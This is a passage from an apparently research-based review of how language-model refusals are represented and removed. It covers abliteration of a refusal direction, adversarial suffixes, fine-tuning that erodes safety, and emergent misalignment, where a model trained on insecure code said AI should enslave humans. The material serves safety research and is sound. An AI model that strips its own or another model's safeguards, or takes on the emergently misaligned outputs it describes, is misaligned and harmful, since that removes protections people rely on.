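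The inserted direction affected the whole of each answer, not just the opening phrase, since Gemma's refusals included invented reasons that suited each subject. The answers also show that a model's stated reason for refusing may have little to do with the cause. The reason given in one refusal was the dangers of machine learning, but Gemma refused because the researchers had changed its activations.

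The original paper shows this test's results as bars without exact rates, so models are harder to compare here than in the removal test. The researchers thought the result unsurprising, given what Zou and colleagues had found. It is mainly useful alongside the removal test, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, including damage that stops it from writing sensible text. But a direction unrelated to refusal would be much less likely to also produce fluent refusals when added.

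### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues say the permanent edit has a minimal effect on other capabilities, and most of their benchmark scores support this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be noise.

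There were exceptions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a test of math word problems that seems unrelated to harmful requests. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models.

The individual drops on TruthfulQA are modest, but all 13 models scored lower after the edit. If the edit had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all 13 falling would be 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. The true chance is somewhat higher because models from the same family resemble one another, but coincidence is still a poor explanation.

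The researchers point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. On such questions, the tendency that makes a model decline a harmful request may also make it reject a false premise. If so, removing refusals itself lowers the score, and choosing the direction more precisely might not prevent this. The benchmark scores alone can't confirm this explanation, since they don't show why the edited models chose different answers.

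*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes that such benchmarks would miss. It compared two newer models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen, with abliterated versions from a single publisher. The original models never refused the decision task in 10,800 decisions, so any change had to be a side effect. The edited models decided differently from the originals. The edited Gemma also expressed less confidence than its original, while the edited Qwen expressed more. With only one edited version of each model, it is hard to say how much of this comes from abliteration in general and how much from that publisher's method. Still, the results are a good reason not to take "minimal effect" on a few benchmarks to mean that only refusal changed.

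None of the benchmarks described here measures security work. An edited model could keep its school mathematics score but get worse at analysing malware, or it could show a skill that refusals had hidden.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. The removal test suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition test suggests that it is sufficient, but both conclusions need qualification. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still refused 1% of the harmful requests after the removal, and nobody can test every request a model might receive. The direction is also sufficient only inside a working model, because the model's other parts have to turn it into words.

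The effect may also depend on where and how often someone adds the direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, adding a harm direction once at one layer had no effect on the output, and the direction faded within about two layers. When the researchers added it again at every step of writing, much of the refusal came back.

Even a perfect result on both tests would leave most of the computation unexplained. Suppose a model infers what the user wants, classifies the request as harmful or harmless, and passes the result along direction *r* to the layers that write the answer. Removing *r* would stop every refusal even though the model still interpreted and classified requests correctly, and adding *r* would make the model refuse a request it had classified as harmless. The direction would therefore pass both tests, even though it only carries the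 result of the classification. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the forum post, writing that they do not fully understand how the model computes the direction from a harmful request or turns it into a refusal.

They also make no claim about what the direction represents. It might be harm, danger or something people have no word for. The name "refusal direction" looks doubtful because the direction they found in chat models also separates harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model to distinguish the two kinds of request, and safety training then connects that distinction to refusal. This explanation would fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has. It is somewhat at odds with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal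 separately, unless the average difference that defines the direction contains some of both.

### Could the intervention create its own effect?

A more basic worry is that changing an activation might make a model use a pathway that it does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen with activation patching, a method that replaces part of a model's activation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. (Nanda later worked on the refusal study as well.)

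The problem arises when a direction combines a component that varies from prompt to prompt but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the combined direction uses the variation in the first component to change the second. The output then changes as the researcher hoped, although the model never produces its answers that way on its own.

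Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Patching one direction inside a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole component, which includes that direction, did not reduce it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the same comparison to identify interventions whose effect is larger than any the model produces naturally at that point.

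Like patching, directional ablation can produce unusual activations. In the two-number example, the average harmless activation has a component of 1.2 along *r*, which ablation reduces to zero. Ablating the average harmful activation gives (0.08, −0.06), far from the harmless average of (0.8, 0.9). So ablation does not simply turn a harmful request's activation into a typical harmless one. In a real model, how far the result is from normal activations depends on how large the component along *r* usually is for harmless requests.

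There is fairly good evidence that the refusal direction also plays a part in normal operation. In the middle and later layers of Gemma 7B, the test requests varied most by whether they were harmful or harmless, and this variation matched the direction between the two averages.

Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. In the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the suffix reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. This experiment linked the loss of refusal to a drop in alignment with the direction without editing the activations, which is the kind of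 additional evidence that Makelov and colleagues ask for. It covers only one suffix and one small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

### How far "a single direction" extends

The experiment shows that one direction was enough to control refusal in these models, but does not rule out others that could do the same. Later work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

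The researchers also warned that the result might not hold for future models, which would be larger and trained differently. The warning seems justified for at least one newer model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing a direction found at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of the model's refusals into coherent answers. Removing a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning eliminated 88% of refusals, but only because the model stopped producing coherent text.

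### The decision to publish

The researchers judged that publishing a new way to remove a model's safeguards would not introduce new risk, because others had already shown that cheap fine-tuning could undo safety training, and because the base models behind all 13 chat models were public. They also hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage sturdier safety training.

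The argument about fine-tuning is stronger than the one about base models, because a base model is a poor substitute for an edited assistant until someone trains it to follow instructions. But even if people could already remove refusals, an easier method can increase how many do. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, attributes the concern about abliteration to this ease, since the method needs only a small set of contrasting prompts and no further training.

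## Later experiments on where refusal is represented

In 2025 and 2026, researchers confirmed that simple edits to a model's activations can change its refusals a great deal. But they also found several directions where the 2024 experiment had found one, and larger losses of skill in models that reason before they answer. Removing a single direction may therefore leave some refusals in place and affect the model's other behaviour.

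### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as lacking an ability or needing information the user left out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, compares eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers calculated a direction for each category in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same difference-of-averages method as Arditi and colleagues.

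They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Gemma model, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by missing abilities or information.

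Adding the directions had much more uniform effects. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever of the eleven directions the researchers added. They had chosen the test prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, another made it express confusion tersely, and others made it warn about harm or illegality. When a direction is added strongly enough to make a model refuse almost everything, it is hard to see differences in which requests each direction affects, but the researchers report a similar pattern at lower strengths.

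The removal test separates the directions better. It measures how many of a model's original refusals disappear when the researchers remove a direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Average over all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most single-category directions had small effects, but the average over all categories had a large one, so the researchers conclude that the categories share a common component. Their results with a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, further support this conclusion. A small group of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number were specific to one subject or style.

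The size of the common component is less certain. The researchers write in the text that removing the general safety direction made safety-related refusals collapse, while refusal rates for incomplete or impossible requests stayed around 30% to 50%. A collapse is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals that disappeared in Gemma.

### Several directions for the same refusals

A model could also have more than one direction that controls the same kind of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for whole regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

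*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₖ*b*ₖ, with every λ zero or positive,

where the *b*s are perpendicular to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers used an optimisation method to find cones in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, then drew 256 directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

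Removing one of two perpendicular directions is enough to stop a refusal, even though it leaves the other intact. One possible explanation is that later layers combine the two, and the model refuses only when both components are present.

Makelov and colleagues' concern about interventions creating their own effects applies more strongly to this result than to the 2024 experiment. An optimiser selects directions because they change the output, so it could find some that the model rarely uses in normal operation. The cones are good evidence that many directions can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses all of them.

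### Representing harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by harmfulness at one point in the prompt and by refusal at another. Clusters alone can't show that the two representations affect the model differently, so the researchers also ran a causal test. Such a test is difficult because making a model treat a request as harmful usually produces the same response as simply making it refuse.

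To distinguish judging a request harmful from being inclined to refuse it, the researchers followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that is only inclined to refuse should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

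The same research may explain some over-refusal. When Llama 2 refused harmless prompts, its activations still grouped them with other harmless prompts, so the mistake came after the model had assessed the request. The test prompts were mostly questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. Security requests are a harder case because a request to analyse an exploit may resemble a harmful one, and a model might represent it as harmful.

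*HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and is lowest in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines a multilingual model in which the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is weak and peaks in the middle of the network. The change that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to that signal and keeps growing towards the end. A direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts could therefore contain different amounts of each signal at different depths.

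### A learned route from recognition to response

If recognising harm isn't enough to make a model refuse, something must connect recognition to refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) proposes that models learn this connection, called routing, in the training that follows pretraining. In this account, a model detects a concept, routes it to a type of response, and then generates the text.

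Frank tested the idea mainly on political censorship in Chinese models, because developers have taught their models to handle the same questions differently. Human reviewers read four models' answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5 gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, GLM-4 was accurate in 88%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded 59% of the questions. Yet a simple classifier could identify politically sensitive questions from each model's activations, with at least 93.8% accuracy on topics left out of the classifier's training.

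When Frank didn't leave any topics out of training, the classifiers scored 100% on both the real labels and labels he assigned at random. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Its score on its own training examples is therefore little evidence that a model "knows" a request is harmful.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap outside politics, in how models respond to questions about invented people and things. Gemma's activations separated real from invented names perfectly, but the model still made up answers most of the time. Llama refused such questions. In both models, the direction that detected invented names was nearly perpendicular to the one that affected the response, so the angle between them alone couldn't predict what a model would do.

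Frank's follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looked for the components that do the routing. In three models, it found evidence that an attention head partway through the network helps start a refusal and that later heads strengthen the signal. Disabling the earlier head had little effect on what the models wrote. Human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unaltered Phi-4-mini, 32 with the earlier head disabled, and 8 with ten heads across several layers disabled. Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests after an intervention on a wider group of heads, so the Phi result may not carry over to other models.

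### What each account predicts will survive

These accounts lead to different expectations about an altered model.

| Account | What removal should take away | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| A single direction | All refusals of harmful requests | Nearly everything else |
| Many directions with a common component | Most refusals, if the edit removes the common component | Some specialised refusals, such as those of incomplete questions |
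| Separate harm and refusal | The tendency to decline | A representation of harm that a monitor could read |
| Learned routing | The link between a topic and a type of response | Recognition of the topic, and knowledge of it if the model stores that separately |

The best-supported finding is that models can still recognise harm after their refusals are removed. Zhao and colleagues showed this for fine-tuning, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar result for removing a direction from Olmo 3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score for moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). This is a fairly weak test because the model refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with.

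A surviving representation of harm could still help an organisation limit spillover. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses this representation and tested it on harmful requests that the models had accepted. It caught 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

The evidence that knowledge survives is more mixed. Frank removed the political-sensitivity direction from four models and concluded that three of them then answered accurately. However, the number of answers from those three models that reviewers judged accurate rose only from 15 of 32 to 17 of 32. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false accounts of history, replacing the Tiananmen protests with Pearl Harbor. In tests at several strengths of the intervention, 39% of its answers described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 1% were accurate.

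Frank thinks Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that they are sensitive. Removing the ordinary safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events, so the damage depended on which direction he removed. If an edit had a similar effect on security topics, a team could get confident false answers instead of refusals.

A team can test whether a model has some kinds of knowledge without altering it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that includes cybersecurity. Both models refused some questions when they had to write an answer, but almost never when they had to choose a letter from A to D. They chose correctly about as often on the questions they otherwise refused as on the rest. Picking the right option is much easier than repairing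 a server, so a good score doesn't establish that a model can do the work. A team can also learn very little from multiple-choice scores about whether a model's refusals are intact.

### Models that reason before answering

The 2024 experiment used chat models that begin their answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which gives them many more points at which to settle on a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four of them. (Arditi also led the 2024 study.)

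The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each model write five chains of thought per prompt, and generated five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains did, so the reasoning affected whether the model refused, and the outcome was not settled before the reasoning began. On prompts where the chain made the most difference, the opening sentence often determined the outcome in a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

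Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the earlier chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that had solved 80 of 100 problems would then solve 56 to 76. Most losses in the 2024 experiment were much smaller.

Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in reasoning models. They may instead have missed the best direction. One of their two methods averaged activations over the whole chain of thought, which may have picked up parts of the reasoning process along with refusal. Either way, the losses are a serious concern for security work, which often depends on long chains of inference, although the researchers did not test security tasks.

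### When refusal becomes deflection

An edit can also change the form of a refusal without making the model any more helpful. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied Gemma-2-9B with two kinds of prompt: harmful requests, and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They used a sparse autoencoder to switch off features linked to each kind and had another model classify the responses. With 20 prompts of each kind, their percentages correspond to these counts:

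| Response | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | About itself, before | About itself, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 20 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Deflection | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The shift to deflection appears mainly in the questions about the model itself, where deflections rose by three as open refusals fell by five. Most of the harmful requests that the model stopped refusing got responses that were neither refusals nor deflections. When the researchers intervened later in the network, the harmful requests also produced three deflections. With so few prompts, a few different responses could change the pattern. The researchers switched off selected features, whereas abliteration projects out a direction, so an abliterated model may behave differently.

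In the same experiment, the refusal rate for questions about the model fell from 100% to 35% when measured by a phrase search. But the judging model still classified 18 of the 20 responses as refusals or deflections, and its compliance score for the answers hardly changed.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction while asking Gemma about itself. Gemma kept refusing, but it used words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" more often, up from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The direction therefore affects how the model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses.

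Developers can produce a comparable shift through training. Frank found that the refusal rate on politically sensitive questions in Chinese fell from 25% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, but an automated judge gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for slant. Measuring only refusals would have wrongly suggested that the censorship had ended.

### Which findings conflict

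Several of these results are compatible, even though they seem to conflict, because they describe different things. For example, the 2024 result can hold even if a whole cone of directions controls refusal. The heads that Frank identified are also compatible with a single direction, because a direction describes a signal in the activations and many heads can contribute to that signal. Projecting out the direction removes all of their contributions, whereas disabling one head removes only its own.

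A similar explanation applies to two results about whether models share a direction. Frank took the political direction from Qwen3-8B and applied it to GLM-4, where it had almost no effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal representation carries over from a standard language model to one with a very different, attention-free design. That study first rotated the representation to fit the second model's activations, which Frank didn't do. Two models can have the same internal arrangement in different coordinates, much as two maps of a city can have north at different edges. The studies also tested different behaviours, so neither refutes the other.

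The eleven-category study is harder to reconcile with the 2024 experiment. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Removing one direction eliminated almost all refusal phrases in 2024, but removing the general safety direction eliminated only 14.1% of refusals in 2026. The later study used different prompts and a trained classifier instead of a phrase search, so it may have counted deflections that the earlier method missed. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but checking would require running both edits on the same prompts.

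Researchers also disagree about where refusal comes from. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares the refusal direction in the finished Olmo 3 model with its closest counterpart in the base model. Their cosine similarity is only 0.155, and the paper concludes that later training builds most of the refusal mechanism. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3 already has working refusal circuits, which change gradually during safety training. Both may be right, since the two studies used different models and a circuit could keep many of its components while the direction of its output changed. If base models do contain working refusal circuits, leaving safety examples out of training won't guarantee a model that never refuses.

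For security teams, the most important disagreement is whether an edit can reduce refusals on one topic alone. Researchers who altered 24 open-weight models reported in July 2026 that they could do this for cybersecurity, giving one very large model as an example. That claim holds only if the altered model still refuses other harmful requests, such as those about weapons or fraud, as often as before.

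An edit aimed at security refusals could easily weaken other kinds of refusal too. The eleven-category study found a component common to many kinds of refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are similar across different types of risk.

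## Fine-tuning that weakens safety behaviour

Unlike removing a refusal direction, fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, because training on new examples also changes behaviour that the examples don't cover. A security team that fine-tunes a model on its own material only to improve the model's work may make it refuse less without noticing.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of ordinary questions and tasks. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

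| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (tasks about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The models still handled most of the harmful instructions safely, so fine-tuning had weakened their safety behaviour without removing it. In every case, it weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. The researchers suspect that either the original safety data or the pretraining text covered these subjects less well.

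Longer training didn't always raise the harmfulness rate further, probably because overfitted models become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A low harmfulness rate after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model has become less capable without becoming safer.

Later studies found that fine-tuning on narrower data also weakened safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code, and *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. Researchers disagree about how often this happens to well-meaning users. According to *DataRx* (2026), an earlier study of task-specific fine-tuning concluded that benign users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. *DataRx* argues from its own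 experiments that this conclusion may understate the risk.

Differences in the data could explain part of the disagreement. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a small subset of examples seems to cause most of the damage, so two harmless-looking datasets of the same size could have different effects. The paper identifies failed tool calls and direct responses as possible causes, and transcripts of a security agent's work would probably contain many of both.

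### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. This may explain why fine-tuning on mathematics or everyday tasks can affect refusals. On their harmful test requests, Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

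To see how far into a reply the change extends, they compared chat models with their base models on the same harmful answers. For a request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, they calculated the KL divergence at each position *k*:

*D*ₖ = KL( *p*_chat(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ‖ *p*_base(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ).

In both Llama 2 and Gemma, *D*ₖ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. After the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

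In a second test, the researchers made base models start their replies with a refusal phrase and then write the rest. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. With a refusal opening, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models already learn in pretraining that text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin with a refusal.

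Ordinary training methods teach a model little about refusing beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals usually refuse from the start, so the examples don't show how to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

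This would make refusals easy to overwrite. Suppose a chat model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a token in the middle a probability of 0.8. In fine-tuning, their losses (−log *p*) are about 6.9 and 0.2, so the first token has a much larger effect on the weight updates. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, the opening tokens had the highest losses, and the model's predictions for them changed the most. After only six updates to the weights, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

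That experiment used harmful data, so extending the explanation to harmless data is an inference. Most examples in an ordinary instruction dataset begin by answering, and training on them may make a compliant opening more likely for every kind of request. The suspicion about direct responses in *Follow the Gradient* is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

There are several competing explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists accounts in which safety depends on a small share of the weights, a fine-tuned model reverts towards its pretrained state, or training moves the weights out of a "safe basin", a region where an aligned model stays safe. Some of these explanations could be true together, because the first-tokens account concerns a model's output while the others mostly concern its weights.

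Newer work also suggests that refusals don't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) staged preference training differently and measured how strongly the resulting models suppressed unsafe text. Suppression averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, compared with 3.3 after standard training.

A model may recognise harm even when it does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues. This signal is barely detectable in the activations of the reply's own tokens, but it becomes clear when researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

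The first-tokens account may also fit reasoning models less well, because Yamaguchi and colleagues saw refusal develop gradually over the chain of thought in one such model.

### Training on cybersecurity material

Fine-tuning on security data might weaken safety behaviour more than fine-tuning on school mathematics, since much of the data describes attacks. For *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 instruction-response pairs on subjects such as malware, phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. The dataset deliberately mixes educational and malicious content.

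The researchers measured safety against a list of ten common weaknesses in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. A testing tool generated attacks, and GPT-4o helped score each model from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Fine-tuning lowered every model's score on every weakness. Scores fell most for prompt injection, where an attacker uses crafted input to change what a model does. All seven models improved on CyberMetric, a benchmark of 10,000 security questions.

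| Model | Prompt injection score, before | After | CyberMetric accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 66.1% | 74.8% |

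The safety scores measure resistance to attack, which is broader than refusal. A model could refuse an open request for malware and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Obeying hidden instructions may be worse for defenders than complying with open requests, because defenders give models material that attackers wrote, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its breach.

ElZemity and colleagues say they can't tell from their results how much the benign and the malicious examples each contributed to the losses. A team that trained only on incident reports and hardening guides might see much smaller losses. The study shows that training on a mixed dataset like this one is risky, but it doesn't show that training on defensive material alone is risky.

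The gains are also probably smaller than they look. CyberMetric questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Phi 3 Mini scored below that both before fine-tuning (4.8%) and after it (19.2%), probably because many of its answers were in a form that the scoring couldn't parse. Some of the improvement in other models may likewise come from learning to give a clear answer.

The paper also gives two different baselines for Llama 3 8B on a smaller set of 80 questions. Its table shows a rise from 38.75% to 82.50%, but the text gives the baseline as 81.25%. The table lists 81.25% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the text may be using the wrong model's figure. If 81.25% is correct for Llama 3, the gain is only 1.25 percentage points.

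### When insecure code changes more than code

Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour unrelated to refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They first reported this effect in 2025, naming it emergent misalignment, and analysed it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

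According to Nature Asia's press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions. In some of its misaligned answers, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered harmful or violent advice. Because the researchers selected the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

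The control experiments matter most for security training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. A referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File* similarly says that it did not appear when users had asked for deliberately insecure code. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. One plausible reading is that training a model to slip flaws into an unsuspecting user's code teaches it something general about harming people, while training it to write a flawed program for a class teaches it only to do as asked.

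A replication in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives this reading some support. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, compared with 13.4 on the paper's general alignment benchmark. The researchers suggest that the model may treat undisclosed flaws as a form of deception. But nobody has fully explained why misalignment spreads from one task to others.

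Legitimate security datasets mostly resemble the harmless controls, since their prompts make clear that the user wants to study an exploit or practise fixing a flaw. Emergent misalignment is therefore a weak argument against training on them and a better one for preparing them carefully. If a team removed the explanations from its data and left vulnerable programs as answers to ordinary coding requests, it would nearly recreate the original experiment. The controls also don't show that a model keeps refusing harmful requests, because it could stay friendly in conversation and still become more willing to fulfil them.

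Fine-tuning on insecure code does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites another group that found none in Qwen3-32B. In the paper's own tests on open models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, models that were better aligned at the start tended to degrade more (a correlation of −0.60). The paper cautions that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, and a better-aligned model also has more alignment to lose.

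Further fine-tuning meant to correct misalignment can make what remains harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its system prompt resembled the original coding data. A team that fine-tunes a model for coding should therefore test its general behaviour in a coding setting as well as in ordinary chat.

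### Exposing a skill and adding one

If a model scores higher on security tasks after fine-tuning, it may have learned something new, or it may just have stopped refusing tasks that it could already do. The two possibilities correspond to the two factors in

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 tasks and completes 30 of the other 50. If it attempted all 100 at the same success rate, it would complete 60 without becoming more skilled. Removing refusals could not raise the score of a model that already attempted every task.

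Before OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe using reinforcement learning, first to reward compliance with unsafe requests and then to improve the model's skill in each field. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model's scores on general benchmarks held up.

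The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the original model would not have revealed this knowledge. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

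The cybersecurity results were very different. The original model had never refused any of the tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden skill to expose. The researchers also trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, but this added little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

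The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches, and these problems had little to do with security knowledge. Web browsing, training on a stronger model's successful solutions, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points. Browsing helped little because the model didn't try it in 74% of cases.

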